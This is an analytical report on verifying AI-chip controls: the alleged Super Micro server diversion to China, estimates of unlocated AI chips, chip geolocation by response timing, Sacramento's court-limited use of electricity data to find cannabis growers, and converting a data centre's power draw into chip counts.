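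If the allegations are true, the plausibility check worked but the follow-up failed. The compliance team noticed that the orders were large, stopped shipments and asked where the servers would go, but then accepted an answer that came through people who wanted the sales to continue. A lease supplied by the tenant is weak evidence because the tenant can fabricate it. Confirmation from the landlord would have been harder to fake, as would a record from the electricity company showing how much power the building could draw. When asked, the data-centre operators in the Megaspeed case contradicted the account given to US officials.

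Under an AI agreement, the party under suspicion should not choose its own examiner. A supplier should not be the only examiner either, since the supplier loses money whenever an order stops. Nvidia was in this position with Megaspeed, one of its largest customers in the region. This is a reason to have someone else repeat Nvidia's count, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

Super Micro then conducted an on-site audit in August 2025, and the Commerce Department conducted an inspection in December. Prosecutors allege that the group set out to deceive the people conducting both. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the servers the Commerce official came to check had already gone to China.

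The December inspection came about seven months after the $510 million in shipments. At a nuclear plant, the IAEA sets its deadline for detecting diversion according to how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Chips need no such conversion, so a buyer in China can start using a server soon after it arrives. An inspection months later may establish what happened but cannot prevent much of it.

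A site that passes an inspection may still be missing chips. If inspectors cannot tell real chips from substitutes, checking a larger sample does not help. The evidence that prosecutors describe came from sources other than inspections, mainly the defendants' encrypted messages and surveillance camera footage. Criminal investigators with search powers can obtain such evidence, but inspectors under an AI agreement probably could not, unless its members had agreed in advance to keep camera footage and hand it over.

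### Where the charges stand

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. The plea is much stronger evidence of diversion than the megawatt calculation, since Sun has admitted taking part, but it doesn't establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

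Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial was due to begin in November 2026. According to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded records from Super Micro that might matter to the defence. Chang, whom prosecutors described in March as a fugitive, has not appeared in court. The allegations against both remain unproven.

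Super Micro itself faces no charges, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) on the day the indictment became public. It has cut ties with all three defendants, and in August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

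## Counting the world's AI chips: how many cannot be placed

The Megaspeed and Super Micro cases each concerned tens of thousands of chips bought by one company. Researchers have also tried to account for AI chips worldwide, by comparing estimates of how many manufacturers have sold with estimates of how many belong to known owners. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used a world total of 20.2 million. Of these, 15.7 million had a named owner. The other 4.5 million were divided only into those belonging to Chinese customers (1.12 million) and those belonging to everyone else (3.36 million). Researchers had identified the sites of only 15%.

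The numbers come from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips, but they are H100-equivalents, as *Largest AI Data Center* shows by comparing operational H100-equivalents with the same 20.2 million. The difference matters because an inspector counts physical chips. Epoch AI equates about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with 250,000 H100s, so a gap of a million H100-equivalents might be only 400,000 Blackwells. The total is also out of date, since it covers deliveries only up to the end of 2025. Manufacturers delivered about half of it during that year.

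### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

No public register of AI chips exists. Nvidia makes most of them, and Epoch AI estimates how many by dividing the revenue from each model by its average price. It attributes about $126 billion of revenue outside China up to October 2025 to the H100 and the similar H200. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

Epoch AI can check its results against two figures that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has disclosed. Its full model, which uses different prices for each year, gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s, while Huang said 4 million. For Blackwells it gives 2.54 million, 15% below Huang's 3 million. The other manufacturers disclose less. Epoch AI estimates Google's output from the revenue of its supplier Broadcom, and Huawei's from analysts' reports. The high end of most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the low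 end. Epoch AI leaves out smaller manufacturers, which it thinks have less than 10% of the world's capacity. That could still be as much as 2 million H100-equivalents.

The ownership figures are less direct, because Epoch AI does not track chips to their buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. Epoch AI compares these estimates with what the companies spend on equipment, and adjusts some by a percentage point or two to match Nvidia's statements. For example, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft's purchases and converts that share into a number of chips.

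The table combines these estimates with Koopmanschap and Barten's totals. Its first figure, 71% of the world stock, is the five American companies' share according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | Shares of Nvidia's revenue, plus Google's and Amazon's own chips |
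| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 0.85 | Its reported chip numbers and power capacity |
| xAI, an AI developer | 0.55 | Capacity of its two main data centres |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 | Sales of models made for China, plus Huawei's output |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | Remainder |
| Total | 20.2 | |

The first three rows add up to 15.7 million, so these seven companies are evidently the known owners. "Traced" is too strong a word for these chips, because Epoch AI mostly assigned them by dividing up revenue.

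### From 15% located to 46%

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. The 15% figure dates from the launch of Epoch AI's data centre database. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites then held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten applied the old percentage to the newer total.

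Coverage has improved greatly since then. *Largest AI Data Center* puts it at 26% on 31 March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46% of operating capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share at unidentified sites could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

Epoch AI expanded its research between March and September, so many chips probably went from unlocated to located without anyone moving them. Coverage also depends on what each country publishes. Only three of the 86 sites were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. A verifier that treated every unlocated chip as suspicious would penalise countries whose building permits and company reports are hard to obtain.

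### A ceiling of about a million

Koopmanschap and Barten use the 4.5 million unaccounted-for chips to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They expect that researchers could trace much of this total with more work, leaving "on the order of a million" chips. Since nobody can hide more chips than are missing, they treat that remainder as an approximate limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

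Most of the chips in the leftover groups are probably not hidden. Epoch AI groups Chinese customers together because it has not yet estimated their individual holdings. The "everyone else" group includes dozens of neoclouds, companies that run their own AI models, and government laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Another large category is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects supported by governments outside the United States and mostly owned by companies. Sales to these projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. An owner can be missing from the table just because it is too small for analysts to study.

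Any error in the amounts subtracted also changes the remainder. Epoch AI published its ownership estimates on 6 April 2026 and corrected them nine days later, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake inflated that category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the supposed hidden cluster. Each percentage point of the world stock wrongly credited to a large company changes the remainder by about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

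The limit could also be too low. It assumes that every chip with a known owner is where it should be, but Microsoft or Google could in principle keep chips at an undeclared site, as could a state that controlled such a company. Errors in the production estimate can also leave chips uncounted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI assigns all of them to Google, so another 500,000 would not increase the unexplained group.

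Electricity and cooling limit a single hidden cluster more tightly. A million H100-equivalents would need a site about as large as Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Epoch AI's *Data Centers* ranks second in the world by computing capacity. Abilene's computing equipment can draw 824 MW, and cooling and other infrastructure typically add 20% to 50%, for a total of about 1,000 to 1,240 MW. Spreading the chips across several sites would be far easier. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively conceal them. A million H100-equivalents would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

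### How many chips smugglers took to China

Some of the unassigned chips have certainly been smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of the same quantity, one based on chips leaving legal trade and the other on chips for sale in China.

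For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false, and then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The second adjustment is much larger and rests on little evidence. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, partly because investigators detect similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any reduction for false allegations, 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply these totals:

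- If 80% comes to light: about 350,000
- If 25% comes to light: about 1.1 million
- If 10% comes to light: about 2.8 million

After both adjustments, the median is 530,000.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid these sellers and arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

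Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, started from that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI based much of its seller calculation on the same work.

Megaspeed's missing chips account for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases, although Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. A verifier could not use the total as evidence that Megaspeed's chips were smuggled, because the total already includes those chips. Epoch AI also quotes a press report that Nvidia catalogued equipment "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" across Megaspeed's sites. That count is good evidence that the gap of 50,000 was a shortfall at the sites, not just a difference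 between sales records.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia correctly reports sales to its largest customers, so the smuggled chips would come from the 3.36 million chips belonging to everyone else. Smuggled chips make up a fifth of that group on the median estimate, with a full range of 9% to 48%. That is a high share, but it is a share of chips rather than owners, so a few large smugglers among hundreds of honest companies could account for it.

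C4ADS (2026) looked for individual transactions instead of estimating a total. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. In trade records for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the same price per chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips.

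Together these add up to about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and the government records covered only six months. Some of the university purchases were bundled into contracts worth millions of dollars. Epoch AI's estimate omits less, but it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. C4ADS's purchase records would be more useful to an inspector than Epoch AI's estimate because they identify buyers.

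A large order can also draw attention. Epoch AI describes a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff, who came to check that the equipment was properly installed, not to look for smuggling. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

### Why legally owned chips are not running

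Even if every owner were honest, many delivered chips would not yet be in running data centres. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers. The chip then has to go into a server, reach its owner and be installed, which can take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI.

The number of chips in this pipeline is roughly the delivery rate multiplied by the delay. Manufacturers delivered more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or about 190,000 a week. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips into service in early 2025, but only five weeks by the end of the year. At any time, about 1 million H100-equivalents would be waiting if every owner took five weeks, and about 2.5 million if every owner took three months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a delay of several months for the chips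 that OpenAI uses, so the higher figure may be more accurate. Ordinary delays could account for more chips than the supposed hidden cluster contains.

Some of these chips are waiting for electricity. Epoch AI calculates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025 and had 497,000 in operation, which leaves 23,000, or 4%, waiting for new sites to get power. Epoch AI also puts the number waiting at 79,000, but that does not match its own totals.

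Political decisions can leave far more chips in storage. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report from 5 November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. The United States had begun to license such sales, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so this stock is almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The chips and their servers would draw nearly 900 MW in use but draw nothing in storage, so comparing export records with electricity use in mainland China would show a large discrepancy with an innocent cause.

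Export licences are an even worse guide to where chips are. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. No public record shows how many arrived. A verifier that counted approvals as deliveries could look for chips that were never shipped.

Manufacturers also hold stock. Nvidia had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Epoch AI leaves this out of its ownership figures, but a verifier starting from factory output would have to include it. In its separate data on chip components, Epoch AI counts materials as used even if the chips are unfinished or still in the manufacturer's warehouse.

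Failures remove fewer chips. If the 0.45% annual replacement rate at the American supercomputing centre applied everywhere, owners would replace about 90,000 H100-equivalents a year. Retirement could soon remove many more. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years and doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. By the end of 2026, nearly all of the more than one million AI chips Nvidia sold in 2023 will be out of use if they last three years, or still running if they last six.

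Epoch AI gives no figures for spare chips, warranty returns or legal resale. Spare and returned chips are on an owner's books but not in its racks. A resale does not change the world total, but a chip may disappear from the register or appear twice if only one party reports the sale. Rented chips can also be counted twice if both the cloud company and its customer declare them. Epoch AI avoids this by assigning rented chips to the cloud company, and a declaration would need a similar rule.

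### What tracking would remove

Much of this uncertainty exists because researchers have to infer the number of chips from financial data. Tracking production would replace that estimate with a count. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few companies can make the necessary parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record almost every new chip, but an agreement would still depend on declarations and searches to account for chips that had already left.

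If the record of each sale, return and disposal included the chip's serial number, a verifier could recognise the same chip in two declarations and follow it through several resellers. The verifier could also check the Hong Kong stock by opening a random sample of boxes. Records that list only servers are much less useful. Crawford describes Chinese financing records that include up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, many of them in Shanghai, but do not identify the chips inside.

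Neither measure shows where a chip is today. Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating this by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known location. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, must be within 200 km of the server. The chip has to prove its identity when it replies, or another machine could answer for it. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

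Response times are better evidence of a chip's location than an internet address. Crawford reports that the security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips with addresses that appeared to be in China, but warned that the traffic might have been relayed from elsewhere. Response times still cannot identify a building, and they may not even identify the country. Hong Kong is next to the mainland city of Shenzhen, so a check accurate to 200 km could not show whether a chip had crossed between them.

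The method also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they are switched off and cannot respond. Transit and storage are among the most common innocent reasons for a shortfall. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking response times first, then inspecting by video or on site if something looks wrong. With 600,000 H200s in storage, a rule that treated every unresponsive chip as an anomaly would immediately overwhelm the inspectors. Owners would need a way to declare chips as stored, and inspectors should visit the warehouse first.

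By late 2026, companies and governments had adopted only parts of such a system. Nvidia's new tracking requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States, so it leaves out other owners and other manufacturers' chips. On 19 November, the Commerce Department introduced licensing requirements for certain advanced chips and for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. These requirements give the department more control over who uses the chips, but a licence does not confirm where the chips are.

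BIS also has limited means to check what companies report. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in July 2026 that a small budget and outdated technology were hampering its existing checks. They thought the $450 million the government had requested for the agency for 2027 would not fully close the gap. They suggested that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, but no accreditation system existed at the time. They considered location checks and the other measures in their report achievable within about a year, and thought that experience with export controls could later help verify an international AI agreement.

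## Household electricity records as grounds for a search

Chips that researchers cannot locate still draw power when they run, so a verifier might look for them in electricity companies' records. Police and utilities have already searched such records for signs of cannabis growing and cryptocurrency mining, which also use much power and which people also hide in ordinary buildings. The best-documented programme ran for about a decade in Sacramento, California, where the public utility gave police lists of homes that used a lot of electricity. In November 2025 a court ruled that the utility had broken state privacy law.

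### How Sacramento chose homes

The programme began around 2014. According to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), a police captain set it up with the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) after a rise in violent crime and dangerous building conditions linked to illegal cannabis growing. The police wanted to find growers before a fire or robbery drew attention to them.

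The threshold for a suspicious home fell by 60% over the next nine years, from 7,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that later sued over the programme. Those thresholds equal average draws of about 9.6 and 3.8 kW. The City says the police changed the threshold several times, most recently in 2022, because growers were switching to more efficient equipment to avoid detection.

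Each reduction also brought in more people who were not growing anything. SMUD analysts admitted that a large house, air conditioning or a heat pump could explain high use, and one of them had used 3,500 kWh at home in the previous month. The lawsuit's other examples included a heated swimming pool, Christmas lights and cryptocurrency mining.

Usage was only the first test. The City describes the process as it stood from July 2023:

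1. A civilian police employee asked SMUD for every home above 2,800 kWh in certain zip codes (postal districts).
2. SMUD sent the customers' names, addresses and total use for the previous month.
3. The employee deleted addresses outside the city and returned the list.
4. SMUD checked the remaining homes for a daily cycle of 12 or 18 hours of heavy use. Growers typically light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12.
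5. The employee removed the names from SMUD's final list and passed it to police officers.

In October 2023 this process reduced 4,800 addresses to four. The next three lists contained nine, six and nine addresses. If the four October addresses included every grower among the 4,800, the usage threshold alone had wrongly flagged at least 4,796 homes, or more than 99.9%. The second test helped because its errors had different causes from the threshold's. A large house uses more electricity, but its use does not normally rise and fall on a grower's timetable.

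The police response also depended on how much electricity a home used. Homes using between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh generally received a warning letter, which gave the customer 30 days to correct any violation and asked for a reply. If nobody replied, the police usually requested newer usage data and investigated further if the pattern continued. If a home used more than 8,000 kWh, or officers had dealt with the occupants before, the police generally skipped the letter and looked for other evidence, for instance by viewing the house from outside. They applied for a search warrant only if they found enough evidence.

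Most proposals for AI agreements lack an escalation rule with numbers like this one. The rule reserves the letter for weaker cases, where an innocent explanation is more likely. The letter gives a grower a month to remove the plants. That may satisfy a city that mainly wants the growing to stop, but a verifier trying to find out whether a state had cheated would lose its evidence.

### How often the police were wrong

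Nobody has published the number of mistaken visits. The City's brief, citing an expert report, says that officers carried out 575 search warrants based on SMUD data from 2018 to 2023, and that 97% led to the seizure of illegal cannabis. At that rate, about 558 searches found cannabis and 17 did not. But the brief also cites the report for a different claim, that nearly 97% of all investigations into illegal growing began with SMUD data. That figure would measure how heavily the police relied on the data rather than how accurate the data were.

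The 97% success rate, if accurate, covers only homes where officers had already gathered enough evidence for a warrant. It leaves out people who received a letter or a police visit but were never searched. It is also weak evidence about the latest lists, because the police averaged 96 of these warrants a year from 2018 to 2023, while the four lists from October 2023 to December 2024 named only 28 addresses in total.

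EFF says SMUD passed more than 33,000 tips about high-use homes to police. This total isn't comparable with the number of successful searches, so dividing the searches by the tips, which gives under 2%, doesn't produce a reliable success rate. The tips span about a decade and may include the same home several times, and SMUD also shared data with other law enforcement agencies. A single list of 4,800 addresses would make up a seventh of the total, so EFF may be counting entries on the long lists, most of which the City says its officers never saw.

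One alleged mistake is known in detail because the resident joined the lawsuit. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who uses a wheelchair, describes two visits by county sheriff's deputies. On the first, a deputy allegedly pushed past him and searched his home without a warrant. On the second, deputies said SMUD had told them that he used too much electricity, and they accused him of growing marijuana. They threatened to arrest him when he asked for a warrant. Nguyen says nobody in his home has ever grown marijuana. EFF attributes his high electricity use to a spinal injury.

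SMUD argued in its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) that Nguyen was not a SMUD ratepayer and that none of the people suing had experienced the searches or data sharing they complained of. Nguyen says that SMUD supplies his electricity and admitted to him that it had given his data to the deputies. The court ruled that the advocacy group lacked standing to sue but granted relief to Nguyen and another resident, Khurshid Khoja.

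Human judgment also influenced which homes came under suspicion. EFF quotes SMUD analysts who called one home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian" ("4k" meant 4,000 kWh), and says a police official removed non-Asian names from one list. Fines for cannabis growing came to nearly $100 million in two years, and owners of Asian descent received more than 85% of them. SMUD denies that it edited lists to leave only Asian-sounding names, but this doesn't contradict the allegation about the police official. A numerical threshold therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment if staff can decide which results to pursue.

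### What the court decided

California law generally bars a public utility from sharing a customer's electricity data. One exception allows disclosure when a law enforcement agency asks in connection with an "ongoing investigation", and the case depended on what those words mean.

The City argued that its continuous search for violations of one cannabis ordinance was an investigation. It also argued that the exception could not require strong evidence against a particular home, since police with that much evidence could get a court order. SMUD said the law obliged it to hand over the data on request. EFF and its co-counsel replied that police were requesting data on whole neighbourhoods to find a suspect.

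Judge Shelleyanne Chang agreed with EFF on this point. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the judge called the programme "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code" at the hearing. In the written order, the judge held that regular requests for whole zip codes, without any report or other evidence of a crime, were not an ongoing investigation.

The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (8 January 2026) found that SMUD broke the law by answering requests that covered entire zip codes, arrived on a regular schedule and used a SMUD form preprinted with the words "ongoing investigation". SMUD must stop producing lists in response to such requests unless there is an actual investigation. The ruling is narrower than some descriptions of it, since SMUD may still share data about a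 home that police are investigating.

The court denied every claim against the City, which had argued that the privacy statute restricts only the utility, not whoever asks for the data. It also rejected the claim that the programme violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. EFF disagrees with that part of the ruling because SMUD searched detailed meter data for the police and told them what it found.

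### Three levels of suspicion

The weakest ground for a search is general suspicion, a belief that some people in an area are breaking the law. Sacramento police had this when they requested the lists, since they knew growers operated in the city but not where. Individual suspicion requires specific facts about a particular person or address. Probable cause, which American police normally need for a search warrant, requires a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in the place they want to search.

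High electricity use combined with a grower's lighting cycle gives police some reason to suspect a particular home. The City accepts that this pattern is not proof, and says this is why it does not "generally" seek warrants on electricity data alone. "Generally" allows exceptions, but elsewhere in the brief the City says without qualification that police do not seek warrants just because an address is on the final list.

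In the California case *People v. Stanley* (1999), as the City recounts it, police asked a utility to install an extra meter on a pole outside a house where they suspected someone of stealing electricity to grow marijuana. The meter showed that the house was receiving much more electricity than the utility was billing for. Police used this and other evidence to get a warrant, and they found signs of marijuana growing.

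The appeals court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the amount of electricity delivered to their home. The total cannot show whether someone is firing pottery or growing orchids, tomatoes or marijuana, which makes it less intrusive but also weaker evidence. An hourly record shows more about what happens inside the home, so it is more useful to police.

The US Supreme Court considered a more revealing technique in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents pointed a thermal imager at an Oregon home and found that part of it was unusually warm, which suggested the lamps used to grow marijuana. They got a warrant based on the scan, electricity bills and tips from informants, and found more than 100 plants. The Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search and presumptively required a warrant, because the agents used a device not in general public use to learn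 about the inside of a home.

In 2018 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, where the city ran the electricity company. The court held that recording a home's electricity use every 15 minutes was a search, but a reasonable one, since the city collected the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. It warned that it might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or if police could get them more easily.

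Sacramento falls between these cases. The police received monthly totals, as in Stanley, but SMUD chose the final addresses by examining hourly readings. The City argued that telling police a home had a 12-hour cycle revealed nothing private. The experts disagreed about how much hourly data can reveal. SMUD said in its brief that the residents' expert, Stephen Wicker, had previously thought only readings taken at least every half hour threatened privacy, but now thought hourly readings could too.

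None of these cases shows a court approving a warrant on a usage figure alone. Stanley and Kyllo both involved additional evidence, and the Naperville case did not involve a warrant.

### Raids on cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency mining resembles AI computing more closely than cannabis growing does, because miners also run racks of specialised chips day and night. Their steady electricity use would not match a grower's 12- or 18-hour cycle, so the Sacramento pattern test would tend to exclude them. The test would also miss a single server with eight H100s running steadily, although at full load it would use about 7,300 kWh a month, well above the usage threshold.

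Kuwait, which bans cryptocurrency mining, began a crackdown in April 2025 during a power shortage. Officials focused on homes with abnormal electricity use, particularly in Al-Wafrah, south of the capital. The electricity ministry said about 100 homes there were used for mining and that some consumed up to 20 times as much electricity as a normal house. After the raids, it reported that the area's electricity use had fallen by 55%.

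A fall that large is good evidence that mining was widespread, because mistaken raids on ordinary homes would have saved little electricity. Some of the fall may have come from miners who switched off their machines before anyone visited. The ministry's figures do not include how many homes officials entered or how many of those had no mining equipment.

Cryptocurrency mining is legal in Malaysia, but many miners steal the electricity. The energy ministry said in November 2025 that investigators had found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of about 4.6 billion ringgit, or an average of 333,000 ringgit per site. A miner who bypasses the meter may have a low bill and so would not appear on a list of heavy users. The utility has to look instead for signs of tampering or for electricity it supplied but did not bill, as the police did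 in Stanley.

Malaysia did not publish the number of mistaken visits either. The figure of 13,827 premises covers only successful inspections, so without the total number of inspections, nobody can calculate how often inspectors found nothing. If an AI verifier published only the violations it found, its members couldn't calculate this rate either.

### From homes to data centres

A search for hidden data centres would also flag many innocent heavy users, since some large industrial sites draw as much power as a data centre. The verifier would have far fewer sites to check than the Sacramento police, for whom SMUD searched the records of 650,000 customers on each request, so it could write to each owner and ask for an explanation. Such a letter would probably alarm a company's compliance office less than it would a household.

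Electricity thresholds for AI inspections would also tend to fall. Sacramento police lowered theirs because growers needed less electricity for the same crop, and newer AI chips need less electricity for the same computing. According to the server figures used to check Super Micro's sales, an H100 server draws about 1.25 kW per H100-equivalent, and a B200 server about 0.7 kW. A threshold of 10 MW for H100s would therefore have to fall to 5.6 MW to detect the same computing capacity in B200s, and a larger number of ordinary factories and warehouses would exceed it. The parties to an agreement could require a vote on each reduction, with an estimate of how many more compliant sites would exceed the new threshold.

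They would also need records of who requested data and what happened next. EFF's lawyers had to subpoena other agencies because SMUD had kept few of its communications with police. The case produced nearly 100,000 pages of documents, including a text message in which a SMUD employee prompted a police officer to request data on two addresses. If an electricity company could prompt inspections of its customers in this way, these records would help the verifier judge whether the company had treated its customers equally.

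Much of the legal reasoning applies only to homes, which courts protect strongly because electricity data can reveal when people sleep, shower or go out. A data centre has trade secrets and perhaps military work to protect, but nobody's domestic life. Its owner may still have rights against searches under national law, so a government would need to make sure it could grant inspectors access before promising it.

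Probable cause is also the wrong standard for inspecting a state. It protects people from a government that can force its way into their homes and put them in prison, and an international inspector can do neither. States can agree to inspections on much weaker evidence, as they did for the IAEA's special inspections. They could also accept random inspections, which require no suspicion.

A data centre's declaration also gives the verifier a figure to compare with the meter reading. Sacramento households never stated how much electricity they expected to use, so SMUD could only compare their use with a fixed threshold and a typical grower's timetable. If a data centre declares chips that need at most 100 MW, including cooling, and draws 140 MW, the evidence is closer to the unbilled electricity in Stanley. An honest site would not produce that gap merely by being large, but a faulty meter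 or an undeclared factory on the same connection could.

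## Power readings: what electricity reveals about AI computing

To compare a data centre's declared chips with its electricity use, a verifier has to convert the number of chips into megawatts. The rule of thumb used so far is that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, but the true figure can be half or twice that, depending on the chip model, the surrounding equipment and how heavily the chips are used.

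### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers do the conversion. They start with the power of a whole server, because a chip needs processors, memory and fans around it. They add 14% for other computing equipment, such as the network, and then 20% to 40% for cooling and power losses. The lower figure is for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings tend to be more efficient. With eight chips in a 10 kW server, the sums for 10,000 H100s are:

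- Chips alone, at 700 W each: 7 MW
- Complete servers: 10,000 × 1.25 kW = 12.5 MW
- With the network and other computing equipment: 12.5 × 1.14 = 14.25 MW
- With cooling and power losses: 14.25 × 1.2 to 1.4 = 17 to 20 MW

The rule of thumb therefore fits only a site whose average draw is 50% to 60% of its peak.

A verifier with a meter has to work backwards from a site's power draw to its number of chips. Suppose a site draws a steady 10 MW. If it holds H100s, loses 30% to cooling and power supply, and runs at 70% of its peak, it has about 7,700 chips. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time. The range for average load is an assumption, and the other ranges come from Epoch AI's factors and the server figures above.

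| Assumption | Range | Chips implied by 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Power per H100, with its share of server and network | 1.22 to 1.43 kW | 9,000 to 7,700 |
| Extra for cooling and power losses | 20% to 40% | 8,400 to 7,200 |
| Average load, as a share of peak | 50% to 100% | 10,800 to 5,400 |
| Chip model | H100 or B200 | 7,700 H100s, or 5,500 B200s (13,800 H100-equivalents) |

If all the assumptions err in the same direction, the estimate ranges from 5,000 to 13,700 H100s, or up to about 21,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are B200s. Most of the spread comes from the load and the chip model. A declaration can establish the chip model, and inspectors can confirm it on a routine visit. The load is harder to establish because it changes from hour to hour and only the owner knows what the chips were doing.

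The conversion from power to computing capacity also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, with 237 MW for computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, so computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold while power grew 1.7-fold. A verifier who applied the 2026 ratio to 395 MW in 2028 would infer about 332,000 H100-equivalents, undercounting the site's capacity by more than half a million.

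These errors are large compared with the discrepancy in the hypothetical state, where 12,000 undeclared chips would add 12% to the power that 100,000 declared chips need. Power use would rise by the same amount if cooling and power losses went from 20% to 34%, and a hot summer could account for part of that increase. The comparison of one buyer's servers with Thailand's data-centre capacity was convincing only because the mismatch was so large.

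A verifier without access to a meter can estimate a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI does this by counting the cooling units and the fans on each one, and believes its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If these errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the test used for nuclear material can be applied to them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would flag a site that appeared to draw at least 1.54 times its declared power. A site would have to actually draw about 2.4 times its declared power to have a 95% chance of being flagged.

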